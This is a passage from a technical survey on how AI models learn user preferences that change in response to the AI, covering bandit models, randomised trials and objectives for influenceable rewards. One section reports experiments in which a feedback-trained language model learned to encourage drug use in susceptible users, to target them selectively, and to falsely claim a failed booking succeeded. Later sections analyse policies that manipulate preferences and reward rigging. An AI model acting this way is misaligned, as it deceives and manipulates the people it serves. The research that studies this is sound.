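| Forever | Learnable from a small region | EIRD, with a diversity requirement | $T^{3/4}$ |
| About $T^c$ rounds or longer | Smooth | EIRD | $T^{1-c/4}$ |
| About $\sqrt{T}$ rounds | Smooth and scale-bounded | Nearly every mix | $T^{3/4}$ |
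| A fixed number of rounds | Scale-bounded, with rewards that seldom change | Nearly every mix | $T^{5/6}$ |
| A fixed, very short time | Smooth only | EIRD | Linear for a very long time |

In the last row, a few recent choices can put the user in a huge number of distinct states, each with its own best menu. The platform keeps encountering new states, even though the user's scores follow a fixed rule and the rewards stay the same.

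### Boredom and recovery

Simpler rules can be much easier to learn. For example, the contrary tea drinker's reaction to a drink depends only on how often she has had it in the last two days, including today.

Malik, Li and Singh (2022), in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, study users of this kind, for whom the expected loss from an action is an unknown function of how many times the learner has taken it in the last $m$ rounds, including the current one. They compare the learner's loss with that of the best possible sequence of actions, taking into account how the user would have reacted to that sequence, and call the learner's excess loss "complete policy regret". Against the contrary drinker, an assistant that serves tea every day has zero policy regret, but its complete policy regret is $T-1$.

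With $K$ actions, the assistant has only $mK$ numbers to learn, which is 42 for two drinks and a memory of 21 rounds. Without the tally structure, preferences with the same memory could work like a combination lock, where a drink pleases her only if the previous 20 drinks followed one particular sequence. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences, and finding the right one takes on the order of that many rounds.

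If she reacts the same way every time, the assistant can try each drink at each tally and then plan, with a total regret of at most $(m+1)K$, or six rounds' worth for the contrary drinker. If her reactions are noisy, Malik and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret of order $mK\sqrt{T}$ and a lower bound of order $\sqrt{mKT}$, up to logarithmic factors. Regret grows more slowly with $T$ than the $T^{2/3}$ rate for general memory-bounded adversaries because her rule stays the same, so what the assistant learned last month is still true.

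The algorithm behind the upper bound considers every plan that repeats after $\sqrt{T}$ rounds and gradually discards those that are clearly worse. It can't try them all, so at each stage, for each action and tally, it plays only the remaining plan in which that combination comes up most often. From the losses it records, it estimates how well every other remaining plan would do. It records nothing in the first half of each trial, so that earlier choices don't distort the losses. But for two drinks and a million rounds, it starts with $2^{1000}$ plans, far too many for a computer to list. The learner must also know $m$ or an upper limit for it. The bound has a constant of 1,200, and for a noisy version of the contrary drinker, with 95% confidence, the bound exceeds the number of rounds until $T$ reaches about six billion.

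A tally drops an old choice all at once. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, let boredom build up and wear off gradually. Each item has a satiation level $s_t$, which stays at zero until she first has the item. Apart from random noise, it then changes by

$$s_{t+1}=\gamma(s_t+u_t),$$

where $u_t$ is 1 if she has the item in round $t$ and 0 otherwise. Having it gives her $b-\lambda s_t$, so $b$ is her enjoyment when it is fresh and $\lambda$ measures how much boredom takes away.

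Suppose that tea and coffee both have $b=2$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$. If she gets tea every day, her enjoyment falls from 2 to 1.5, then 1.25, and eventually to about 1. If she alternates between them, it settles at about 1.67. Liu and colleagues prove that without noise, taking identical items in turn is the best plan. An assistant that always serves what she would enjoy most that day ends up doing this without needing to know $\gamma$ or $\lambda$.

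When the items differ, serving the drink she would enjoy most each day can lower her total enjoyment. Suppose tea has $b=1$ and coffee has $b=1.75$, with the other values unchanged. Over three days, this rule serves coffee twice and then either drink, since she would enjoy them equally on the third day, for a total of $1.75+1.25+1=4$. Serving coffee, tea and coffee gives $1.75+1+1.5=4.25$, because her enjoyment of coffee partly recovers on the day she drinks tea.

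If the assistant knows the dynamics, it can plan a limited number of rounds at a time. Liu and colleagues show that planning $\sqrt{T}$ rounds ahead loses at most order $\sqrt{T}$ in total reward compared with the best plan for the whole game. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, planning 100 rounds at a time loses at most 200 over 10,000 rounds. If the assistant doesn't know the dynamics, it can use their Explore-Estimate-Plan algorithm, which serves each item repeatedly, estimates how quickly boredom builds and fades, then plans with those estimates. The algorithm's regret is sublinear compared with a planner that knows the dynamics and plans equally far ahead.

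### A user who is still finding out what she likes

Someone who asks for more coffee after drinking it for a week may have come to like it, or she may have discovered that she always liked it. The models so far assume the first explanation. Under the second, her preferences are fixed, but her requests still change in response to what she gets.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this second case. In each round, the human asks for an option, and the assistant provides either that option or another one. The human then experiences the reward. Each option's average reward stays fixed. The assistant has to help the human learn about the rewards, but it sees only her requests and never the rewards themselves.

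If she already knew what she wanted and only made random slips, the assistant could easily do well by always serving the drink she has asked for most often. For example, if she asks for the better of two drinks 70% of the time and enjoys it 0.5 more than the other, the assistant's expected regret is at most 6, however many drinks it serves.

The same strategy can fail permanently if she is still learning. Suppose she knows that tea gives her 0.5. Coffee gives her 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, so it is better on average, but she doesn't know that. She starts with coffee and afterward asks for whichever drink has the higher average so far. With probability 0.3, her first cup is bad and she asks for tea the next day. If the assistant breaks ties in favor of her latest request, it serves tea from then on. Her error doesn't average out like random noise, because she never gets the further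 experience with coffee that would correct it. This alone gives an expected regret of about 60 over 1,000 days.

Chan and colleagues show that the assistant can avoid this trap if she asks for the drink with the highest average so far more often than she asks for any other. The assistant usually serves her most frequent request, but occasionally it serves each drink regardless of what she asks for. It does this less and less often but never stops. The average regret then tends to zero.

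A human who learns better on her own isn't always easier to help. Suppose she asks for the same drink again if the last one was good and a different one if it was bad. On her own, she has linear regret, because she switches away from her favorite drink whenever it is bad. But if each drink is either good or bad, an assistant can infer from her next request whether the last one was good. It can then run the best available bandit algorithm as if it had seen the rewards. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the human and assistant together had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help.

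This works only if her requests carry enough information about which option is best. To keep its probability of choosing wrongly among $N$ options to at most $f$, the assistant needs at least $(1-f)\log_2 N-1$ bits of this information. For 16 options and a 10% error rate, that is 2.6 bits.

The simulations also measured the harm from using the wrong model of the human. One type of simulated human usually chose the option that had done best so far and sometimes chose at random. An assistant trained on the right model of this human raised the total reward over 50 rounds by 2.13 compared with the human acting alone, while an assistant that assumed the human already knew what she wanted lowered it by 3.95. All the humans in these experiments were simple algorithms, and the results don't show which of them a real person most resembles.

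An assistant that only watches can learn less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a predictor that tries to infer a human's rewards from her choices. If the only assumption is that her regret is sublinear, the predictor can identify what she prefers but not by how much. Suppose she drinks tea every day. She might value tea at 1 and coffee at 0, or both at 0.5, and her regret is zero either way. The best compromise is to guess 0.75 for tea and 0.25 for coffee, which is off by 0.25 for each drink in both cases. Observing her drink tea on more days will never reduce this error.

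Identifying the preferred option is easy by comparison. Each day, the predictor assumes that she likes best what she chose the day before. If her own regret is at most $f(T)$, acting on these predictions has regret of at most $1+f(T)$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend this to several situations, such as mornings and evenings, by copying her last choice in each one. The 1 in the bound then becomes the number of situations. The extension also requires mistakes to be reversible, an assumption the paper doesn't state. If a wrong first guess could lead to a permanently worse situation, the resulting regret would grow with $T$.

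More becomes visible if she chooses noisily in a known way. A Boltzmann-rational human picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is her current estimate of its reward and $\beta$ measures how consistently she picks the better ones. Once her estimates are accurate, the frequencies of her choices reveal the differences between rewards:

$$R(\text{tea})-R(\text{coffee})=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p(\text{tea})}{p(\text{coffee})}.$$

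With $\beta=2$, a record of 731 teas and 269 coffees means that tea is worth 0.5 more to her. If her own estimation errors add up to at most order $\sqrt{T}$, the predictor's errors do too, apart from a logarithmic factor. This holds once she has tried every option, provided none of them becomes too rare. The same error bound applies to every option, and it is inversely proportional to the probability of the option she picks least. With two drinks, the bound is 50 times larger if she picks one of them 1% of the time than if she picks each half the time. The predictor also has to know $\beta$. If the true value were 1, the same record would mean that tea is worth 1 more to her.

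The two assumptions describe different people. The Boltzmann-rational drinker loses 0.5 on each of her 269 coffee days, about 135 in total, and she keeps losing at that rate even after she has learned exactly what she likes. An observer can infer how much she prefers tea only because she keeps choosing coffee. If she always chose tea, she would be better off, but the observer could tell only that she prefers it, not by how much.

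## Testing whether people's preferences react to an assistant

If more people ask for tea in January than in October, the cause may be the weather or the assistant's earlier choice to serve tea. The oblivious setting allows preferences to drift with the weather but not to react to the assistant. A designer can tell the two apart by randomising what the assistant does in the early rounds and then comparing what people want later.

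### The test and its size

Suppose the assistant tosses a coin for each user to decide whether to serve her only tea or only coffee for ten days. On the eleventh day, everyone chooses freely between the two drinks under the same conditions. The weather affects both groups alike, so any difference between the groups' choices must come from the earlier drinks or from chance.

| Cause of change | Choose tea at the start | After ten days of tea | After ten days of coffee | Difference between groups |
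|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift only | 50% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Reaction only | 50% | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Both | 50% | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

A trial with only the tea group would record the same rise from 50% to 60% in the first two rows.

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. To distinguish choice rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group then needs about

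$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people. For 50% and 60%, that is $7.85\times0.49/0.01\approx385$ per group. Halving the difference to five points roughly quadruples the number, to about 1,560, and a difference of one point requires about 39,000. Recording more choices from each person helps less than recruiting more people, because one person's choices resemble each other. If any two of her choices have a correlation of 0.5, ten choices per person reduce the 385 only to 212.

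A trial of this kind can reject the oblivious assumption but can't confirm it. With 385 people per group and a 50% choice rate in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +7 points. A reaction well inside that range could add linear regret if it never faded. The averages can also be equal because opposite reactions cancel out, for example if half the users grow fond of tea and half grow tired of it. To detect that, the designer would have to give each person several blocks of tea and coffee in random order.

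Ten rounds may also be too few to show an effect if a user has a long memory. Suppose a user's memory weighs all past choices equally, as in the first model of Agarwal and Brown, and she has had 990 drinks, half of them tea. Ten more teas raise the share of tea to 50.5%, and ten coffees lower it to 49.5%. If she chooses tea with a probability equal to its share, the two groups differ by one percentage point, which a trial with 385 people in each group will probably not detect. Yet a thousand days of only tea would raise the share to about 75%.

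A difference on the eleventh day doesn't show that the memory is long, either. To test that, both groups would first have to get the same drink for $m$ days, as in the earlier check of a memory limit.

### Why logs are not enough

An assistant's logs contain far more rounds than any trial, but the assistant chose its offers based on what it had learned about each user. Suppose half the users choose tea over coffee 80% of the time and the other half do so 20% of the time, regardless of what they were served before, and the assistant mostly serves each user her favorite. In the logs, people who were mostly served tea choose it 60 percentage points more often than people who were mostly served coffee, although the servings didn't change anyone's preferences. A designer can adjust for known tastes, but not for a change of mood that the assistant picked up from a conversation and the log doesn't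 record.

Logs are more useful if the assistant draws its offers at random and records the probabilities, as Exp3 can. Comparing users who were offered tea with users who weren't, when all had the same history and the same chance of the offer, amounts to a small randomised trial of one day's offer. Longer histories quickly become too rare to compare. For example, if every offer is a fair coin toss, only one user in 1,024 on average is offered tea ten days in a row.

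### A changed preference, a changed report or a changed context

A user who picks tea after ten days of coffee may have come to like coffee less, which is a changed preference. She may also like coffee as much as before but pick tea so that the assistant will serve coffee less often, which is a changed report. Or the coffee may have kept her awake, so that she wants something milder today, which is a changed context. In all three cases the learner's losses depend on its earlier actions, so a guarantee for oblivious losses doesn't apply. The cases call for different responses, but the learner can't distinguish them from a single choice on the eleventh day.

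Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to isolate changes in what people reported. They told half of their 750 participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and gave each participant one of three randomly chosen descriptions of how the algorithm learned. The descriptions didn't affect which songs the player recommended during the experiment. Participants who believed the algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who believed it relied mainly on listening time. Nearly half of all participants said they also adjusted their behavior on real platforms, and some said they ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

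These users' tastes could be oblivious even though they adapted their clicks to what they believed about the algorithm. The experiment varied those beliefs rather than the algorithm's past behavior, so it doesn't measure how people react to past offers. It does explain another weakness of logs, which is that a platform sees only the clicks and can't tell how much of each one reflects taste and how much reflects strategy.

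Even asking people what they want can change their answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that expressed preferences vary with the wording of a question and with whether people choose, rate or price the options. Hunger and other bodily states change what people want, and choosing an option can raise a person's opinion of it, especially if her preference was weak. A trial should therefore ask both groups the same question in the same setting. It could also leave out the opening question for a random half of participants to test whether asking it affects the results.

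### Earlier experiments on ratings and exposure

A displayed recommendation can affect what people say about a product even if the product stays the same. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), by Gediminas Adomavicius and co-authors, reports three controlled laboratory experiments on anchoring, the tendency of a judgment to move toward a number the person has just seen. In two of them, the researchers surveyed people's preferences for television programs immediately after viewing. According to the abstract, the effect was continuous and linear over a range of distortions in the displayed predictions, so a prediction twice as far off shifted ratings about twice as much.

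That is evidence of a smooth response to a number on a screen, whereas Agarwal and Brown's smoothness assumption concerns the response to a history of choices. Viewers may also have changed only what they report, since someone can enjoy a program no more than before and still give it a higher score. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, treat such shifts as biases and look for ways of displaying ratings that would reduce them.

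Psychologists have long known that exposure can change tastes in either direction. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) collects experiments that could serve as a basis for models of recommender users. In one, each additional viewing of a product image raised its rated attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 if the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In others, enjoyment declined over time. Listeners' ratings of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth second and the end of the first minute, and students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points in three days.

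These results are evidence against the oblivious assumption, but they cover only seconds or days, so they can't establish how long a memory lasts. Curmei and colleagues turned the effects into equations and studied them in simulations, but didn't claim that the equations would fit data from real recommenders.

### Trials with conversational assistants

Two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) come close to the tea-and-coffee design. Participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned each participant a partner at random, regardless of that choice, for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human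 stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

In a 28-day trial with OpenAI, reported in the same paper, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice, and asked them before and after the trial whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues. The "before" figures for the short conversations come from the paper's counts of each group's initial choices.

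| Trial | Group | Chose AI before | Chose AI after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | Talked to an AI | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 |
| Five minutes | Talked to a human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 |
| 28 days | Personal topics | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 |
| 28 days | Own choice of topics | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 |
| 28 days | Non-personal topics | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 |

In the short experiments, the difference of 24.6 points is far too large to be due to chance, so people's choice of partner depends on their earlier conversations and is not oblivious. But most of the difference came from people who had talked to a stranger and became less willing to choose an AI. Those who had talked to an AI hardly changed. The paper's claim that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again is therefore true mainly by comparison with talking to a stranger. A third group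 with no conversation would have shown how much each kind of conversation changed people's choices.

The assignment wasn't perfectly random. Participants who waited more than three minutes for a human partner got an AI instead, and a technical error in the first experiment sent a batch of people to one group. The researchers also excluded more people from the human group, mostly because of technical problems or very short conversations. They report that including everyone who had talked to their assigned partner made little difference.

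Participants may have learned about the AI rather than changed their tastes. After five minutes, they found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected, as with the learning user who avoids coffee until she has had a good cup. The researchers also raise the possibility that some people changed only what they reported, asking for the partner they didn't want in the hope of getting the other one.

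In the 28-day trial, drift could explain the overall rise in the share choosing AI, from 25.4% to 31.9%, because everyone used ChatGPT. Drift alone can't easily explain why the rise was 12.8 points larger with personal topics than with non-personal ones. The main doubt is about who remained in the sample, since the analysis covers 981 of the 2,539 people enrolled. The personal group also favored AI by 11.4 points more than the non-personal group at the start, a large gap for random groups of this size. The researchers adjusted for each person's initial preference and still found about three times the odds of choosing AI in the personal group, but the adjustment can't correct for people leaving different groups for different reasons.

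Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied the assistant's manner instead of the topic. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal problems with an AI every other day, and the AI agreed with one group, stayed neutral with another and challenged the third. The fourth group used no AI. Compared with the neutral group, people with the agreeable AI had a smaller gap between their inclination to seek advice from close friends and family and their inclination to seek it from the AI, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people.

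The AI in this trial kept no record of earlier conversations, so any effect that built up over time did so in the participants. Participants with the agreeable AI felt increasingly understood by it, and the increase was steeper than in the neutral group. If only the latest conversation had mattered, the difference between the groups should have stopped growing early on. The steeper increase therefore suggests a memory of more than one conversation, but it doesn't show how many.

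### Liking less and wanting more

The largest of these trials found that two measures of preference can move in opposite directions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to increase or decrease its relationship-seeking behaviour towards users. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and had them hold short conversations with the model every weekday for four weeks.

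In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had fallen to four points. Yet after the month, people who had used the warm versions were more interested in AI companionship, by 5.8 points out of 100. Whether users appear to be losing or gaining interest therefore depends on whether an assistant measures preference by their ratings or their plans.

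Kirk and colleagues also checked the self-reports against behavior by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end. The 44% who did so reported much more sadness at parting. People also differed in ways the averages don't show. About 23% of participants liked the AI less over time while becoming sadder when conversations ended, and about 14% showed the reverse.

This trial is the clearest evidence against relying on a short test. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the AI's warmth had no detectable effect on their interest in companionship a month later. A designer who had run only that study might have called these preferences oblivious. The contrast shows that a null result after one session reveals little about the effect of twenty. It doesn't prove that people have a long memory, because the month-long trial measured interest right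 after the last sessions and the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies.

Interest in companionship peaked with the moderately warm version and was lower with the warmest, so more warmth doesn't always produce a stronger reaction. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through the results for the five versions, which would hide any sudden jump between them.

Opinions may offer better evidence of lasting effects. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Costello and others, in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated their attitude to a political issue before and immediately after talking to an AI, and roughly 36–42% of the immediate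 effect remained about a month later. If preferences behave in the same way, a memory limit of a few rounds is too short.

### Evidence from ordinary use

Observing people who use real systems is easier than running a trial, but the results are harder to interpret. In the survey that preceded their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and that heavy AI users were 11 times as likely to have done so. Heavy use may create a wish for such company, but lonely people may also use AI more, and younger people were more likely to seek it in any case. Comparing users over several years is also difficult because the assistants change. Across 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, they found that relationship-seeking behavior rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

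The same difficulty arises within the 28-day ChatGPT trial. Shi, Fang and colleagues classified 13 kinds of behavior in the conversations, such as sharing problems or expressing empathy, and found that 12 of them predicted a later preference for AI. The trial did not randomise these behaviors. Someone who is starting to like the AI will probably confide in it more and get more empathy in return, so the correlation would appear even if empathy had no effect.

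Observational evidence on recommenders conflicts with some of the theory. Curmei and colleagues cite audits that found recommended content to be more diverse than what people consume on their own, and others that did not find the strong polarisation that several models predict. These audits are a reason to doubt models in which every user drifts to an extreme, but they don't show that preferences are oblivious. People who follow recommendations may differ from those who don't, and an audit of what a system shows can't establish what its users would have wanted without it.

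### Assistants that learn to influence feedback

The trials fix the assistant's behavior and measure the person, while training experiments do the reverse. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users played by other language models. Within a few rounds, the trained model learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded encouragement, and to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed.

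In the therapy conversations, the model learned to do this even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. It recognised those users by cues in their background and mostly behaved well with everyone else. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped only partly, and sometimes led the model to manipulate users more subtly. A trial that measures only averages could easily miss such an assistant. If the assistant shifted the later choices of 2% of users by 50 percentage points and had no effect on the rest, the average shift would be one percentage point, which takes 39,000 people per group to detect.

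These experiments concern the incentive to influence users and provide no evidence about how real people react. In most of them, the simulated user's preference didn't change. The false booking worked because the user couldn't see the error. She still wanted a ticket, but her report was wrong. The model's advice affected an action that then changed users' later ratings in only one setting, where it advised them on whether to try something harmful. The conversation there lasted two exchanges, and the researchers say it is unrealistic to assume, as this setting does, that harmful actions turn out to be pleasant.

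Later work with real people supports one step in this argument. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three unlabeled AIs, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Training on such choices would reward agreement. Kirk and colleagues likewise conclude that ratings of single conversations overstate how much people will like a warm assistant in the long run. Tomašev and colleagues simulate the resulting feedback loop between users and assistants. Their simulation has separate terms for social change and for the assistant's influence, but they assume the strength of that influence instead of measuring it.

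### Nobody here has tested the worst case

None of these studies tests the pattern in the impossibility theorem, where the human and the assistant currently serve each new preference badly. The studies mostly found other reactions, such as people becoming relatively more likely to choose the partner they had just had, or gradually losing interest in something that had pleased them. These findings make the theorem's worst case look unlike ordinary behavior, but a trial that never varies the assistant's weak points could not have detected it.

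A designer can test directly whether users' preferences react to an assistant. Suppose the assistant handles three kinds of harmless request, and for each user the designer picks one kind at random for it to handle badly. If users don't react, a later request has a one-in-three chance of being the badly handled kind, whatever the user's tastes, because the choice was random. In the worst case, users react by always asking for that kind. About 180 people would be enough to detect a rise in that chance from 33% to 43%.

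A rise in requests alone wouldn't show that preferences react to the assistant, since people may repeat a request that failed. The designer would then have to fix that weakness, create another at random, and see whether requests shifted toward the new one. The fix would satisfy someone who still needs the same thing, whereas the theorem's adversary would move on to the new weakness every time.

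## Deciding which preferences to serve when the assistant changes them

If trials show that an assistant changes what its users want, a designer can't compare two policies only by how well each one satisfies the user. One policy may lead a user to love coffee and another may lead her to love tea, and in either case she may be glad of the policy that changed her. Policy regret accounts for her reactions to a policy, but it doesn't specify which of her preferences to use when scoring the outcome.

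### Four scores for the same ten days

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use the example of Bob, whose assistant can either show him conspiracy theories each day or do nothing. At first, Bob gives a day without conspiracy theories 10 points and a day with them −100. After one day of seeing them, he becomes a believer and gives a day with them 100 points and a day without them −100. If the assistant then does nothing for a day, his original preferences return. The table scores two policies over ten days.

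| Preferences that score each day | Never show them | Always show them | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those Bob started with | 100 | −1,000 | Never |
| Those he ends with | 100 | 1,000 | Always |
| Those he holds that day | 100 | 800 | Always |
| Those he would have held that day without the assistant | 100 | −1,000 | Never |

Bob's starting preferences give the same scores as the preferences he would have had without the assistant, but only because he wouldn't have changed on his own. Suppose he would have become a permanent believer after three days anyway. The preferences he would have had without the assistant then give 400 for always showing him conspiracy theories and −670 for never showing them, so only his starting preferences still favor never showing them.

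If the losses measure Bob's satisfaction each day, an assistant that never shows him conspiracy theories has a policy regret of 700, because converting him would have scored 800 instead of 100. If the losses use his starting preferences, an assistant that always shows them has a policy regret of 1,100. Ordinary regret based on his daily satisfaction is zero for both policies, since each is best for the preferences it produces. A low regret figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the designer states which preferences it uses.

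Two of the rules also depend on how the designer compares the scores of Bob's earlier and later selves. Dividing all the believer's scores by 20 doesn't change how he ranks the options. But always showing him conspiracy theories then scores −55 by the preferences he holds each day and 50 by his final preferences, so both rules now favor never showing them.

### Models in which the reward can change

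Engineers usually describe a decision problem of this kind as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP:

$$\langle \mathcal{S},\Theta,\mathcal{A},\mathcal{T},\{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ contains the states of the world and $\mathcal{A}$ the assistant's actions. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a cognitive state, which covers everything that affects how the person judges an action, including her beliefs and moods. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$, taken in world state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$, leads to $s'$ and $\theta'$. In cognitive state $\theta$, the person scores each step with the reward function $R_\theta$.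 If no policy is best under every reward function she could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous". Bob's problem is normatively ambiguous.

The designer could model this as an ordinary Markov decision process by including Bob's cognitive state in the state of the world. Carroll and colleagues argue that the designer would still have to decide which cognitive state to use when scoring each step. The obvious choice is the one Bob is in at that step, and by that rule the assistant should convert him.

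Standard training methods assume a single, static reward function, so the way engineers collect the data determines which preferences the assistant serves, without anyone having decided it. A recommender system trained on clicks uses the preferences people hold when they click. If Bob's preferences on each day are used to score that day, converting him loses 110 points on the first day and gains 90 on each later day, for a net gain from the third day on. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if the best long-run average reward after a permanent change is higher than any the assistant could achieve without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy influences the person.

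A system that learns a person's reward function once and then maximises it uses the starting preferences. If it learned them while Bob was a believer, it would keep him a believer and convert him back if he changed his mind on his own. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to using the final preferences, since raters judge a response after reading it, and a response can score higher by flattering or misleading them. These correspondences are approximate, but they show how a system can learn to influence people even though nobody meant to reward it for that.

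Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably help. An assistant that looks only two days ahead has no reason to convert Bob. But clickbait benefits the system immediately and erodes its users' trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The third column shows what each would recommend for Bob over ten days.

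| Objective | How it scores a policy | For Bob | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the preferences held at each moment | Always show | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | By the preferences held at the end | Always show | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | By the preferences held at the start | Never show | Can lock those preferences in, or make the later person miserable |
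| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had at each moment without the assistant | Never show | Gives up on improving preferences, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, allowing only policies that leave their development unchanged | Never show | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | By current preferences, one step ahead | Never show | Allows influence that pays off at once, and limits what the system can do |
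| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Requires a moral judgment, and can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | By every reachable set of preferences, none of which may do worse than under inaction | Never show | May allow only inaction |

An assistant judged by preferences it can't change can still have a reason to influence the person. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, so an assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps him in it because it is still scored every day by his starting preferences.

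ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It requires a policy $\pi$ to satisfy

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged from cognitive state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that no other passing policy could improve on for some $\theta$ without making it worse for another. This allows influence that every version of the person would welcome. But Kanwal and Tran object that in real cases it would often recommend doing nothing, and a single far-fetched cognitive state is enough to veto a policy. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative. They suggest that if only inaction passes, the designer should ask whether to build the system at all.

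No rule that uses only these numbers can match most people's judgment in every case. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and give her the same scores as Bob. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but after a nudge she has more energy and is glad of the nudge. Many people would want the assistant to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, though the two problems are mathematically identical. The model arguably leaves out whatever distinguishes the two cases, such as whether the new beliefs are true. Carroll and colleagues agree that this is part of the problem, but they doubt that designers could include every morally relevant detail.

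### Learning a goal without steering it

An assistant that learns its goal while acting on it can influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions meant to prevent this. Let $P(R\mid h)$ be the probability that the learning process assigns to reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations.

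The process is uninfluenceable if the assistant's actions only reveal which environment $\mu$ it is in, and the environment determines how likely each reward function is:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

A reward-learning process is unriggable if, from any point in the history, the assistant's policy can't change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with.

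In the main example, a child asks one of her parents, and the answer determines whether she will become a banker or a doctor. A banker's reward is 10 and a doctor's is 1. Which conditions hold depends on what the child expects her parents to say.

| What the child expects | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor" | Yes | Yes |
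| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Yes | No |
| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | No | No |

If the parents agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled. If all four combinations of their answers are equally likely, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent she asks, so she can't make banking more likely. But when the parents disagree, her choice of parent still decides her career. If she knows that only her mother will say "banker", she can get the answer she wants by choosing which parent to ask.

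A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because this leads to a banker's reward of 9 after the deduction, while asking the father leads to a reward of 1. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor". It avoids asking and goes straight for the banker's money, because banking then still counts as half of its goal. It expects a reward of 4.9, but its reward is −0.1 under the goal its parents would have given it.

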